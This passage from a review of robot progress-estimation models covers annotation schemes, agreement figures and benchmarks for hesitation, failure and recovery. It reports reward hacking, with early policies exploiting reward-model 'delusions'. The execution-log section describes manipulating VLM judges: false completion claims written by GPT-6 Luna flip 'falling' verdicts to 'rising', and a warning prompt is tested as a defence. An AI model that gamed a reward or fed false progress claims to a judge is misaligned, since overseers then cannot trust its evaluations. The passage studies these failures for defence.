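A model can also give an inaccurate score because the image doesn't show which stage the task has reached. A gripper holding a medicine bottle may look much the same before and after the scan. If the image fits progress of 0.3 and 0.7 equally well, a model trained to minimise squared error will output the average, 0.5, which matches neither stage. Predicting the median avoids this when one stage is more likely, but the prediction can jump back and forth as the probabilities shift.

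*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* introduces the model REMORA alongside ReSTEP. REMORA predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels between 0 and 1, then selects the peak closest to its previous estimate. If the peaks are at 0.3 and 0.7 and the previous estimate was 0.68, it selects 0.7. A small memory, updated at every frame, helps it distinguish stages that look alike. REMORA uses only current and past frames, so it can run while the robot is moving.

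The paper compares REMORA with a SARM model trained on the same targets and with a version of REMORA that outputs the median. The correlation in the table is with the targets, not with time.

| Test set | Model | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.0110 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | REMORA with median | 0.0109 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.0177 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.0331 | 0.959 |
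| Bottles | REMORA with median | 0.0604 | 0.870 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.0347 | 0.978 |

The parcel results provide almost no evidence about setbacks because only one of the 196 test episodes contains a mistake. The bottle test has 25 in 120 episodes. On that test, choosing the nearest peak instead of the median nearly halves the error, which is good evidence for tracking one possibility over time. REMORA's advantage over SARM is much smaller, at 0.0016, and SARM orders the frames more accurately. This may be because REMORA sometimes follows the wrong peak for a while. REMORA's curves are much smoother than SARM's on both tasks, which matters if a training method uses the frame-to-frame change as a reward.

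These averages cover whole episodes, and errors take up only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so a model could score well while missing most setbacks. In the worked example, a model that ignored the error and predicted progress rising in a straight line would be off by at most 0.12, and by only 0.036 on average over the stage. That average is close to REMORA's overall error on the bottles, so these results also need a separate score for how well a model tracks falling progress.

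REMORA picks the nearest peak in its distribution, which also suits ReSTEP's targets because they fall gradually. Under a rule like Grana's, the correct score drops at once to its value at the start of the subtask. REMORA might then react late, staying near the old score as long as its distribution still had a peak there.

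## How people annotate progress in failed and partial attempts

Rules like ReSTEP's and Grana's calculate a progress curve from what a person marks in the video. ReSTEP's annotators marked stages and error intervals. Other projects asked people to draw the whole curve, give numbers at chosen moments, judge the quality of the robot's actions, or record events such as a drop. The table shows what an annotator might supply with each method for the attempt where the blue cup slips at seven seconds and the empty arm continues to the shelf.

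| Annotation | What the annotator supplies | How each frame gets its label |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | A line over all ten seconds that drops at the seventh | Read off the line |
| Numbers at chosen moments | 60 at 7.0 s, 0 at 7.3 s, 0 at 10 s | Straight lines between the numbers |
| Subtask boundaries | The end of the grasp, and a note that the next subtask failed | Elapsed time within each subtask |
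| Action quality | "Regressed" from 7 s onwards | Normal stretches raise the label, regressed ones reset it |
| Events | "Lost and not recovered", with a frame from before the slip | No number, only a requirement that later frames score lower |

Camera views also limit what people can label. For *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), annotators used the robot's head camera footage and could load the wrist camera footage if there was any. If the gripper hides the cup from the head camera, an annotator may not notice a lost grasp until the cup appears on the table.

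### Drawing the whole curve

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators at DeepMind draw progress as a line between 0 and 1. As the annotator moves the cursor along the timeline, the interface shows the matching frame. A green band at the top of the scale is reserved for frames where the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The recordings included attempts at other tasks, and about 15% of the human demonstrations in the dataset failed.

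Annotators largely agreed on which moments within an episode were better, but not on the overall scale. One person might put a held cup at 0.4 and another at 0.7. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on the order of frames within an episode, not on the drawn values. If the sketch puts frame q more than 0.2 above frame t, the loss for that pair is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1),

where r is the model's score. The loss is zero once the model scores q at least 0.1 higher than t. Another term pushes frames sketched above 0.85 to a score of at least 0.9, and frames sketched below 0.85 to a score of 0.7 or less.

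This deals with the differences in scale but discards small setbacks. If an annotator lowers the line from 0.6 to 0.45 when a grasp slips, the pair adds nothing to the loss because the difference is under 0.2. Drawing quickly probably also turns some sudden drops into slopes. Cabi and colleagues say that sketching suits tasks where people can reliably compare two moments, but would be hard for tasks that depend on speed or repeat a cycle, such as walking.

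They also used sketching to correct the reward model. Early policies often exploited "delusions", the paper's term for cases where the model gave high rewards to undesired behaviour. An annotator then sketched some of those episodes, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task.

### Asking non-experts for a percentage

*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people with no special training can judge progress. It compared progress, the percentage of the task completed, with "scalar feedback", a 0-to-100 rating of the robot's performance. In one online study, 18 people estimated progress and another 18 rated performance for five recordings of a robot making tea. The table shows the average answers at the end of each recording. The spread is the range of the middle half of the progress answers.

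| Recording | Progress | Spread | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 91.5 | 2.75 | 95.1 |
| Cup dropped onto the table instead of placed, task completed | 89.0 | 15.0 | 62.7 |
| Stirrer missed, robot stirs without it | 61.3 | 21.25 | 23.1 |
| Stirrer missed, robot goes back for it | 94.1 | 8.25 | 82.0 |
| Cup lost at the start | 23.4 | 17.5 | 91.0 |

The wording of the question greatly affects people's ratings. In the last recording, the robot lost the cup, but people rated its performance at 91 because its later movements were good. Their answers about progress averaged 23.

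People also don't seem to give every subtask an equal share. Yu and colleagues counted five of the six subtasks as complete for the robot that stirred without a stirrer. Grana's rule of equal shares would put its progress at 83%, but the average answer was 61%.

The average progress rating from 18 people closely followed a running count that added 1 for each completed part and subtracted 1 for backtracking. The correlation was at least 0.97 for four recordings and 0.895 for the one with the lost cup. Individual progress ratings varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 16 points on each of the four recordings with mistakes. Performance ratings varied more still, at 20 to 28 points, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four. Most teams building robot datasets can't afford 18 annotators per video, so their labels contain individual variation that averaging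 removed here.

Annotating progress took no more work than rating performance. In a separate online test with 20 people per group, the progress group took 22 minutes on average and the performance group took 23, and the two groups reported similar workloads.

Yu and colleagues also recruited 40 passers-by in a university building, excluding anyone familiar with robots. After up to three minutes of practice, each person had one try at using a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar of topping and pour it onto ice cream. The arm then replayed the attempt, stopping after every tenth of the frames for the participant to give both ratings. This method could miss a drop and a quick recovery between two stops.

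Thirty-four of the 40 attempts succeeded, so the dataset has more evidence about imperfect successes than about failures. Many of the imperfections were deliberate. Fourteen participants shook the jar slightly to check the grip, and 17 poured out a little topping first to check their aim. Sensible checks like these can look like hesitation, which makes them difficult to annotate. One person returned the arm to its starting position and began again, and lowered the progress rating to match. Yu and colleagues conclude that adding random noise to perfect demonstrations imitates human imperfection poorly.

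Final progress was below 90 for every failed attempt and averaged 98.8 for successes. However, the participants were rating their own attempts and knew the outcomes. Yu and colleagues also report that progress ratings varied less between participants than performance ratings did, with standard deviations of 11.6 and 25.5, but this doesn't measure agreement because each person rated a different attempt. The researchers excluded two participants who answered 100 every time. With only one rater per attempt, less obvious carelessness would be hard to detect.

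### Signed numbers at chosen moments

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots, and a model cuts the recordings into useful and harmful segments. To train that model, annotators read the instruction and write a plan with milestones from 0% to 100%. They then mark the moments when the task state changes, such as a completed subgoal, a failed grasp or the start of a recovery. They give each moment a number from −100 to 100, where 0 is the starting state. They also describe the state and the action, explain the number, analyse the success or failure, and suggest a correction.

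The negative numbers represent cases where the robot leaves the scene worse than it found it, which a scale from 0 to 1 can't do. If the robot knocks over a full glass on its way to the blue cup, the task is further from completion than at the start. But the milestones only cover 0 to 100, so annotators have less guidance when choosing between −20 and −60.

Straight lines between the annotated points fill in the remaining frames, so the placement of the points matters. Suppose an annotator gives the cup attempt 60 at seven seconds, just before the slip, and 0 at ten seconds. The label is still 40 at eight seconds, when the cup is already on the table. Another point just after the slip would fix this. When a dataset includes the robot's movements, software can suggest moments to label based on changes in motion, and annotators can add, move or delete them. These suggestions could miss the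 slip if the arm keeps moving smoothly, so the annotator still needs to watch the cup.

The dataset has 35,230 annotated records with 464,446 progress points, or about 13 per record. Zhai and colleagues class 14,345 of the records as "non-expert", meaning that their progress numbers fall at least once, whatever the operator's skill or the outcome. The record of the arm that hovers at the shelf until time runs out would count as expert if its last labels were 60, 60 and 60, while a record of a skilled operator dropping a cup and picking it up again would count as non-expert. The category can therefore depend on whether an annotator marks one small dip.

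Each camera view also counts as its own record, so some records show the same attempt. The full set covers 26,615 episodes. Many of the setbacks come from the team's own recordings, in which operators deliberately caused failed grasps, drops and contact with the wrong object.

### Boundaries and action quality

*ARM* (2026) has annotators label whether the robot is progressing, stagnant or regressing between two moments, coded as +1, 0 and −1. The paper argues that giving every frame a numerical score is tiring and leads to inconsistent labels, because people define progress differently. Choosing among three labels is easier, but they don't record how much the robot gained or lost, so Cao and colleagues object to adding them up.

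In one scheme, in-house annotators mark where each subtask ends and whether it succeeded. Within subtasks, they mark intervals of execution as "suboptimal", such as when a screw is misaligned but the robot still holds it, or "regressed", such as when the robot drops the screw. Unmarked time counts as normal. A successful attempt at a subtask takes progress from 0 to 1, and each normal second adds 20 times as much progress as a suboptimal one. If inserting a screw takes five normal and five suboptimal seconds, the normal seconds account for 100/105 of the progress, or about 95%.

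An attempt that ends in a drop needs a different end value, because the subtask never reached 1. For screw insertion, Cao and colleagues set progress just before the drop to

0.95 × min(1, T/9),

where T is how long the attempt lasted in seconds. They chose these numbers from more than 20 trials, some with deliberately caused failures. The latest failures happened just below 0.95, and the fastest attempt took about nine seconds to get that far. In their example, the screw slips after 8.33 seconds, so progress in the subtask reaches 0.88 and then falls to 0.

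The label therefore depends on elapsed time, not on an annotator's judgment of how close a failed insertion came to success. If a robot fumbles for 20 seconds, picks up the screw and immediately drops it, the label still reaches 0.95 just before the drop. Marking all 20 seconds as suboptimal wouldn't change this, because the weights only affect how progress is distributed within an attempt, not its end value.

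### The cost of each method

Cao and colleagues compared four ways of annotating 100 trajectories, with 12 annotators. Annotation time is given in minutes of work per minute of video, with the standard deviation.

| Annotation | Acceptance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct numerical points | 0.76 | 2.6 ± 0.6 |
| Action quality only | 0.90 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 0.96 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
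| Boundaries and action quality | 0.90 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |

A five-minute assembly video would take 7.5 minutes to annotate with the combined method and 13 minutes with direct scoring. Marking only the boundaries is even faster and gives the same curve on a clean success, but it doesn't show a failure within a subtask.

"Acceptance" is the share of annotations that two reviewers, working together, judged to have followed the written protocol without needing revision. It doesn't measure whether two annotators would produce the same labels, or whether the resulting curve is right. Two people could mark the start of a regression three seconds apart and both have their work accepted. Some protocols can also be broken in more ways than others, which may favour the simpler ones. From the description, every annotator appears to have labelled every trajectory. If so, agreement could be measured directly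 from the study's data, which would be more informative than acceptance.

Robometer improved when Cao and colleagues trained it on the new labels. To test this, annotators picked out moments of good and poor execution of the same subtask from different episodes. Replacing Robometer's original training targets with the new labels raised the share of pairs in which it scored the good moment higher from 64% to 84% for the model aeroplane and from 76% to 87% for the model car. The improvement is large, although the comparison uses only 12 poor moments per task and the annotations again come from the project itself.

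The evidence that Robometer's scores fall and recover at the right times is weaker than it appears. The test counts a failure as detected if the lowest score in the three seconds after it begins is even slightly below both the last score before it and a later score after recovery. Cao and colleagues point out that random scores often pass this test. With one score a second, three of the five scores compared are in the window, so the lowest of five random scores falls there 60% of the time. Robometer's 60% on the aeroplane with its original targets was therefore no better than chance, although the larger gain on the car is more convincing.

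### Recording events instead of numbers

*Event2Reward* asks annotators only for what happened, when it happened, and which earlier state to compare it with. Successful attempts can contain a stall, or a regression followed by recovery. For failed attempts, the scheme distinguishes "no further progress" from "unrecovered regression". An example of no further progress is a RoboArena recording in which a robot lifts a roll of tape to the opening of a drawer and holds it there until the video ends. An example of unrecovered regression is another RoboArena recording, in which a robot lifts a banana towards a plate and drops it on the table.

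In training, "no further progress" penalises the model only if it scores later frames higher than the reference frame, while "unrecovered regression" requires the score to fall. "No further progress" is therefore the safer label when an annotator is unsure. An annotator who misses the banana falling and chooses that label gives the model a weak but still correct constraint. An annotator who mistakes a harmless retreat of the arm for a regression teaches the model to lower its score when nothing has been lost.

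The dataset draws on about 100,000 real-robot recordings and keeps 72,592 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol annotated the recordings in two passes. It first looked for likely events across the whole attempt, then examined more closely spaced frames around each event. Where necessary, it also checked later frames to see whether the robot recovered. A person also annotated every retained recording, without seeing the model's annotations.

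Ten people annotated the 8,146 retained RoboArena recordings, with one person per recording. The human and machine annotations had the same main category for 7,133 recordings (87.56%). Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings in which the two annotations conflicted or lacked required information. A timing difference of at least a tenth of the attempt was enough to trigger a review. The reviewers annotated each video themselves before looking at the existing annotations. They supported the human in 1,079 cases and the machine in 230, revised both in 47, and left 14 unresolved. The human annotations were better on the disputed cases, so the separate human annotation was worth the effort.

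The agreement figure itself is harder to interpret, because 7,348 of the 8,146 recordings are failures. Two annotators who each called nine in ten attempts failures at random would agree on the outcome 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The scheme divides failures into two categories, so chance agreement is below 82%, by an amount that depends on how the failures are divided. If both annotators split them evenly, kappa would be about 0.79. If one category contained 80% of all recordings, the same 87.56% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.64.

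Raw agreement on the main category also leaves out disputes over timing. Only 6,776 recordings (83%) had no conflict or missing information of any kind. Independent auditors checked 800 of these and found that 26 needed revision, which suggests roughly 220 errors among all 6,776.

### How closely people agree with each other

The *Event2Reward* figure compares people with a machine. Papers report agreement between people less often, and the available figures mostly concern simpler judgments than a progress curve. *PROVE* (2026) describes an automatic judge of success for mobile robots. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 attempts as successes or failures and matched the original annotator on 95.4%, while the automatic judge matched the original labels on 96.83% of the benchmark. When a judge already matches the labels about as often as a second person does, a higher score may reflect the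 original annotator's habits as much as better judgment.

People find it harder to agree on when a failure happened than on whether one happened. *RoboGaze* (2026) provides unusually thorough evidence, because two people annotated each of its 914 clips. The clips come from world models, which generate video of what a robot might do, so they may contain stranger faults than real recordings. The annotators' agreement on whether a clip contained a failure had a kappa of 0.74. Their overlap on timing, which is the time both marked divided by the time either marked, averaged 0.61 overall and 0.53 for physically implausible events. For comparison, two three-second intervals that start one second apart have an overlap of 0.5.

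Annotators agreed less on longer clips. In clips of up to 15 seconds, kappa was 0.77 and the overlap was 0.64, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 in clips longer than 80 seconds. The overlap leaves out events that only one person marked. A progress model that reacts a second early or late may be as accurate as a second annotator, so tests of falling progress need to allow for timing differences of that size.

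Annotators can time an event precisely when it has a clear physical definition. For *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, one annotator labeled 16 recordings a second time after at least a day. The times marked for 24 contacts between objects differed by an average of 0.052 seconds between the two rounds. This shows the annotator was consistent, but another person might have chosen different moments. Contact is also easier to define than the start of a hesitation.

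None of these figures shows how closely two trained people would agree on a progress curve for a failed robot attempt. The best available indication is the 16-point spread in the tea study, which came from crowd workers. Zhai and colleagues describe their annotation procedure in detail but report no agreement figure. They do count a final score of 90 or more as success, partly to allow for label noise.

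Annotator training also gets little attention, although it could explain much of the variation. Yu and colleagues are an exception. Their experimenter explained both ratings in detail before the replay and again briefly at each of the ten stops. *PROVE* mentions that its main annotator had relevant experience and followed a fixed rubric. Without such details, another team can't tell whether the same instructions would produce similar labels.

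RoboReward's check discarded disputed cases, while *Event2Reward* keeps the original human and machine annotations alongside the final version and marks information that reviewers could not settle. Keeping disputed cases is more useful for testing, because researchers can check whether a model's errors are concentrated in the attempts that people also found difficult.

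## Tests on hesitation, retries and recovery

Annotations within an attempt let researchers test whether a model's score follows the robot through a pause, a failed grasp or a recovery. In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a progress model and a test set for this. The test set, Suboptimal-Value-Bench, has 800 suboptimal trajectories from several types of robot, with human annotations of individual frames.

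### World Value Models and Suboptimal-Value-Bench

Wang and colleagues argue that estimating progress requires both a memory of what has happened and an expectation of what will happen next. Their World Value Model (WVM) builds on a world model, a network that has learned to predict how a scene will develop, whereas most earlier models build on VLMs, which learned mainly from still images or widely spaced video frames. A world model is a plausible starting point because a network that can predict how a slipping cup moves has learned something about slips. But it can predict that motion without relating it to the instruction, so it still has to learn which changes count as progress.

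In WVM's training examples, frames may keep their original order, run backwards as in ReWiND, or repeat to imitate a stall. If a frame with a target of 0.6 is repeated three times, the target can stay at 0.6 for each copy. The repeated frames are identical, but when a real arm hovers at a shelf, it drifts slightly and the camera image flickers. A model could learn to recognise frozen video without learning to recognise a real stall, so it is important to test it on recordings of real hesitation.

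Suboptimal-Value-Bench has two main measures. For hesitation, it uses root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and annotated progress. For retries, it uses a version of VOC. The benchmark index Wizwand lists these results for Wang and colleagues' own model.

| Recordings | Hesitation RMSE | Retry VOC |
|---|---|---|
| AgileX robot | 0.07 | 0.79 |
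| ARX robot | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| RoboSuite (simulated) | 0.04 | 0.75 |

On expert demonstrations, WVM's VOC is 0.94 for Open X-Embodiment, 0.95 for RoboCOIN, 0.92 for EgoDex and 0.99 for Wang and colleagues' own recordings of three types of robot. They report that WVM outperforms the other models on both expert and suboptimal data, and that its scores also improve policy learning.

The score falls from 0.99 on demonstrations to between 0.75 and 0.79 on retries. If the retry score compares the model's output with the order of the human labels, a perfect model would score 1, so the fall reflects real errors. If it instead compares the output with time, even a perfect model would score below 1, so the fall may not be entirely due to errors.

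The hesitation errors are small, but a model that only counts time can also have a small error on a short pause. Suppose a 20-second attempt includes a three-second pause at a true progress of 0.5. If the time-counting model is correct when the pause begins, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.65 during the pause, which gives an RMSE of about 0.09. If it is correct in the middle of the pause, the RMSE is about 0.04. Measuring how much the score changes during the pause would better distinguish a time-counting model from a good progress model.

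Hesitation RMSE covers pauses and retry VOC covers second tries, but neither tests terminal failure. A model could do well on both and still give a rising score to an arm that drops a cup and continues to the shelf without it. Even if some of the 800 attempts end in failure, WVM's results are mainly evidence about hesitation and retrying.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* describes a way to train on retries without assigning a number to each frame. Each recording with a retry has a marked keypoint. When training compares two moments on the same side of the keypoint, the one closer to it should score lower. If the keypoint is a missed grasp at five seconds, the score at four seconds should be below the score at two, and the score at six should be below the score at eight. This produces a dip in the score without anyone having to set its depth. The score falls before the missed grasp even if the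 robot has lost no progress, so the rule suits an estimate of value better than a measure of task state.

The model in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* takes eight frames at five frames per second as input, or about a second and a half of history. That is long enough to show a gripper backing away from a cup, but the model can't detect a mistake from ten seconds earlier unless it is still visible.

### RoboPulse and the direction of progress

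*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called RoboPulse, which measures only whether a model can identify the direction of progress. The model is given two moments from one attempt and decides whether the second shows progress or regression. This doesn't require a common scale, so the same test works for models with different kinds of output.

RoboPulse has 1,800 pairs from 1,622 episodes, covering 816 tasks and seven data sources. It divides them into nine combinations of robot and setting, with 200 pairs each and equal numbers of rising and falling labels, so a model that always answers "rising" gets only half of the pairs right. It also groups the pairs by three sizes of change, because it is easier to notice that a cup has reached the shelf than that a peg has moved slightly closer to its hole. Models that use reference images can also receive the start and end states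 when these are available.

Ji and colleagues want a progress model to meet two conditions. The first is additivity: the change from one moment to a later one should equal the sum of the changes in between. They meet this by giving every state x a score Φ(x) between 0 and 1 and defining the change as

S(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Φ(xⱼ) − Φ(xᵢ).

Under the first condition, additivity, a rise of 0.3 followed by a fall of 0.1 always adds up to 0.2. Any model that gives one number per frame meets this condition, including one that counts frames, so meeting it doesn't show that a model is accurate. The second condition, which RoboPulse tests, is sensitivity to small changes that matter for the task.

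RoboPulse has no neutral answer because Ji and colleagues chose pairs of moments from phases in which progress moved in one direction, and removed intervals with negligible or ambiguous changes. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes stalls, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model that treats an arm hovering at the shelf as advancing. A pair can also be labelled as falling without a real setback, because two moments from a steady advance get that label when shown in reverse order. High accuracy on RoboPulse therefore shows that a model can compare two states, which it must do to detect a drop in progress, but not that it will notice a drop in a continuous recording.

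Several progress models trained on robot trajectories beat both general-purpose foundation models and methods that compare images by visual similarity. The robot-trained models had the strongest results on the smallest changes. This supports training on robot data for fine distinctions, such as alignment, where a description of the scene may be the same before and after the change.

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) follows up with RoboPulse++, which replaces pairs of moments with intervals from recorded policy attempts, using 2,244 human-annotated intervals from 700 episodes. The task is to distinguish rising from falling progress, but the released annotations also include a third label for stagnation. RoboPulse++ is closer to monitoring than the original test because the model receives the whole interval rather than only its two ends. Models detect falling progress less reliably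 than rising progress on RoboPulse++, which agrees with the low falling F1 that Liang and colleagues found for Robometer in their survey.

### Length, position and a misleading log

Intervals from real attempts introduce a new shortcut, because an interval's position in the episode can predict its label. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) drew 120 rising and 120 falling intervals from RoboPulse++ and found that 97 of the rising ones opened their episode, but only three of the falling ones did. This is expected, since a robot has to make progress before it can lose any. Someone who saw no video and answered "rising" for every opening interval and "falling" for the rest would be right on 214 of the 240 (89%). The three VLMs tested averaged between 83% and 92%. They weren't told where an interval came from, but an arm in its starting position could reveal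 that. Clip length is also associated with the label.

To control for this, Zhao and Yang showed each clip forwards and backwards. They kept a falling interval for a model only if it answered "falling" for the original and "rising" for the reversed version. A model that guesses from the clip's length gives the same answer both times and fails the check. Qwen3.7 Flash was right on about 94 of the 120 falling intervals but passed the reversal check on only 74. The count fell from about 107 to 95 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from about 102 to 91 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Roughly a tenth to a fifth of the correct answers may therefore have depended little on the motion in the clip.

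The main experiment tested whether text could overturn the remaining answers. Each model received the instruction, up to 12 frames from one camera, and one line from a supposed execution log. Zhao and Yang used either a misleading line, that the robot was advancing the task and the object was moving toward its goal, or a neutral line of similar length, only about how the frames had been recorded. They also repeated the original question to see how often the answer changed when the question did not.

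| Model | Falling intervals kept | Changed by progress line | Changed by neutral line | Changed on repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

The false claim changed answers 10 to 35 percentage points more often than the neutral line did. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most susceptible, even though the neutral line had never changed its answers. On the 56 intervals that all three models had judged correctly in both directions, the effect fell to 2 points for Gemini but was still 16 for Qwen and 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini seems to rely on the log mainly when the video is harder to judge.

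A false claim that the robot was regressing had a larger effect on rising intervals, at 13 points for Gemini, 38 for Qwen and 56 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Zhao and Yang had expected falling verdicts to be easy to overturn because models detect regression less reliably. Lower accuracy without text evidently doesn't make correct falling verdicts easier to overturn.

Zhao and Yang then tried to approximate what a policy might learn to report if its reward depended on the verdict. GPT-6 Luna wrote eight claims that each task was complete, without seeing the video. For each interval, they took the first claim that changed the answer to "rising" and asked again, counting a success only if the answer was still "rising". The claims succeeded with Qwen on 37 of 73 intervals, while irrelevant lines about the software, selected in the same way, succeeded on seven. For Gemini, the figures were six and eight out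 of 63, so the claims had no detectable effect. In one of Qwen's errors, the robot had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a plate. The right arm never took the pen, but Qwen answered "rising" when the log stated that it had. One of the researchers checked all 37 cases and found that the last frame contradicted the claim in 29. In the other eight, the frames didn't show the relevant state.

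Warning the model that the log might be inaccurate, and telling it to judge from the frames, removed most of the effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the number of changed answers fell from 32 to one. Gemini's accuracy on falling intervals with a contradictory log rose from 0.73 to 0.91, and Qwen's rose from 0.58 to 0.81. The warning also made both models benefit less from a correct log. Asking Qwen to describe the visible changes first, without any advice about conflicts, instead lowered its accuracy on falling intervals with a contradictory log to 0.51.

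This is a serious problem for a system that gives the judge status messages from the robot's controller. A controller that infers success from its own commands may report a completed grasp after the object has slipped, so the messages can be false without being malicious. The problem matters less for most of today's robot reward models, which receive only video and an instruction. Only one of the success and progress judges that Zhao and Yang cite receives other text, which describes the state of a simulator. Zhao and Yang recommend withholding the log when the question is about something visible.

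### RoboValue's two kinds of recovery

While RoboPulse tests one change at a time, RoboValue, by Liu and colleagues, tests how the score changes over a whole sequence of error, correction and outcome. The benchmark has 2,792 test trajectories from 15 simulated and 20 real two-armed tasks. Some trajectories use a different robot from the standard one, and others change the scene, lighting or clutter. A separate set of 3,500 expert demonstrations, 100 per task, is available for training.

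For attempts that go wrong, Liu and colleagues start from the same failure and vary what the robot does next. Suppose the robot drops the blue cup and turns back. The recovery is effective if it picks the cup up, and ineffective if its fingers push the cup further away and it continues to the shelf without it. The two recordings may look almost the same until the gripper reaches the cup. A model that rewards corrective motion will raise its score in both, so a test that only checks whether the score rises after an error can't show whether the model detects successful recovery or just an attempt at it.

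The timestamps separate these stages. Annotators mark the beginning and end of the initial failure, the end of the subtask in which it happened and, in both kinds of recovery, the moment the outcome becomes visible. If the cup slips at seven seconds and the gripper reaches it at eleven, the model's judgment of whether the recovery succeeded is scored only after then, so the model is not penalized for failing to predict the outcome earlier. The interval from seven to eleven seconds is used to test the response to the failure and the attempted correction separately.

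Liu and colleagues use VR controllers to collect every trajectory, including the failures. This lets them record closely matched attempts with different outcomes, which would be hard to get from a policy that fails unpredictably. Like other staged failures, these may differ from a policy's own.

Other trajectories repeat actions to test whether a model can track how many repetitions the robot has completed. A model with only 1.5 seconds of history would often lack the information to count them. RoboValue also pairs videos with changed instructions, as RoboReward does.

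These tests cover models whose scores mean different things, so Liu and colleagues require only that a higher score represent a more favourable assessment. If a model can't compare two moments directly, they subtract its score for the first from its score for the second. Like RoboPulse, this approach works with many kinds of model but doesn't check whether a score of 0.6 means that the robot has done 60% of the task.

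Models that had learned to grade partial outcomes and individual steps were good at connecting the video to the instruction. Reasoning over a history of observations helped models keep track of what the robot had already done. But some models that scored well on forward progress and memory responded poorly when progress fell, and even models that were good at following instructions and estimating progress had difficulty recognising effective recoveries. These weaknesses persisted when the robot or the environment changed.

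Examples of scoring errors include a score that rises while a video plays backwards and one that rebounds after a failed recovery. The second error is probably worse for training, because it rewards the robot for movements that look like a recovery but don't fix the mistake. A model could also discourage correct retries if its score doesn't rise when the robot regains its grip on a dropped cup.

### Measuring recovery with a progress model

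Errors on recovery also affect tools that use progress models to evaluate policies. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* runs a progress model on recorded attempts and calculates several measures from its curve. One is cumulative regret area, the average distance between the current score and the highest score so far:

CRA = (1/(T + 1)) Σₜ [max(Φ₀, …, Φₜ) − Φₜ].

Suppose the scores are 0.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The first three are each the highest so far, and the last two are 0.6 and 0.3 below the peak, so CRA is 0.9/5, or 0.18. A brief deep drop and a long shallow one can give the same CRA. The stagnation ratio is the share of steps in which the score barely changes. The drawdown recovery ratio divides the largest recovery after the biggest fall by the size of that fall. Here it is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

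The tool's developers applied these measures to nine policies on the real-world part of RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark, with Robo-Dopamine as the default progress model. The policy π0.5 had a drawdown recovery ratio of 100%, although it succeeded in only 17% of its attempts. The other eight policies had ratios between 51% and 71% and succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. Spirit v1.5, with a ratio of 51%, never completed a task.

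These figures are compatible, because a robot can pick up a cup it has dropped, returning to its earlier progress, and then stall at the shelf. But they would also appear if Robo-Dopamine's score rebounded when the robot returned to the cup without picking it up, which is one of the errors in RoboValue. The recovery ratio also covers only attempts in which the model's curve falls, so an attempt is left out of the average if the model misses a drop completely. Before anyone uses the ratio to choose between policies, RoboValue's marked outcomes would be a good check on whether a high ratio reflects real recovery.

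### Marked deviations without progress labels

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, use a simpler test that needs no progress labels. For each task, they collect 30 successful and 30 failed episodes. They also select 100 windows from successful attempts in which the robot moved away from the goal, either because an operator made a mistake or because a policy went wrong before someone intervened. A person marks the start of the deviation and the frame where it has failed. The model detects the deviation if

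p(start) − p(end) > δ,

where p is its progress score and δ is the smallest fall that counts. The annotator therefore supplies only two times per window.

The test compares four learned models with the team's own method, graph-retrieved progress (GRP), which estimates the remaining steps without training a progress model. GRP turns frames from past attempts into points on a graph. It connects consecutive points in a recording, and it connects points from different recordings if all three camera views look similar and the gripper is in the same state, open or closed. The end of every successful attempt connects to a common goal. GRP then searches backwards from the goal to find the shortest route from each point to success.

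Suppose the arm is 30 steps from finishing when it drops the blue cup. The scene now resembles one from another attempt that needed 80 more steps, and linking the two adds 5, for a total of 85. If the scale runs to 100 steps, progress falls from 1 − 30/100 = 0.70 to 1 − 85/100 = 0.15. The score can fall during a successful attempt because it depends on the best route through all the recordings, not on how much of this one is left. It is closer to a time-to-completion estimate than to task-state progress, and it assumes the robot could follow the route. A state with no route to the goal gets no training weight.

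| Method | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Success–failure gap | Deviations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 30/30 | 1/30 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| SARM | 26/30 | 14/30 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 29/30 | 8/30 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Robometer | 30/30 | 6/30 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| GRP | 30/30 | 30/30 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

All four learned models recognised nearly every success but fewer than half of the failures. SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 folding attempts in its developers' own test, so its result here is a large drop. These tasks involve precise assembly, where a failed attempt may end only slightly out of position. Robometer detected more deviations than the other learned models but recognised only six of the 30 failures. Detecting that an attempt is getting worse and classifying it as a failure are evidently different abilities, so a benchmark should report both.

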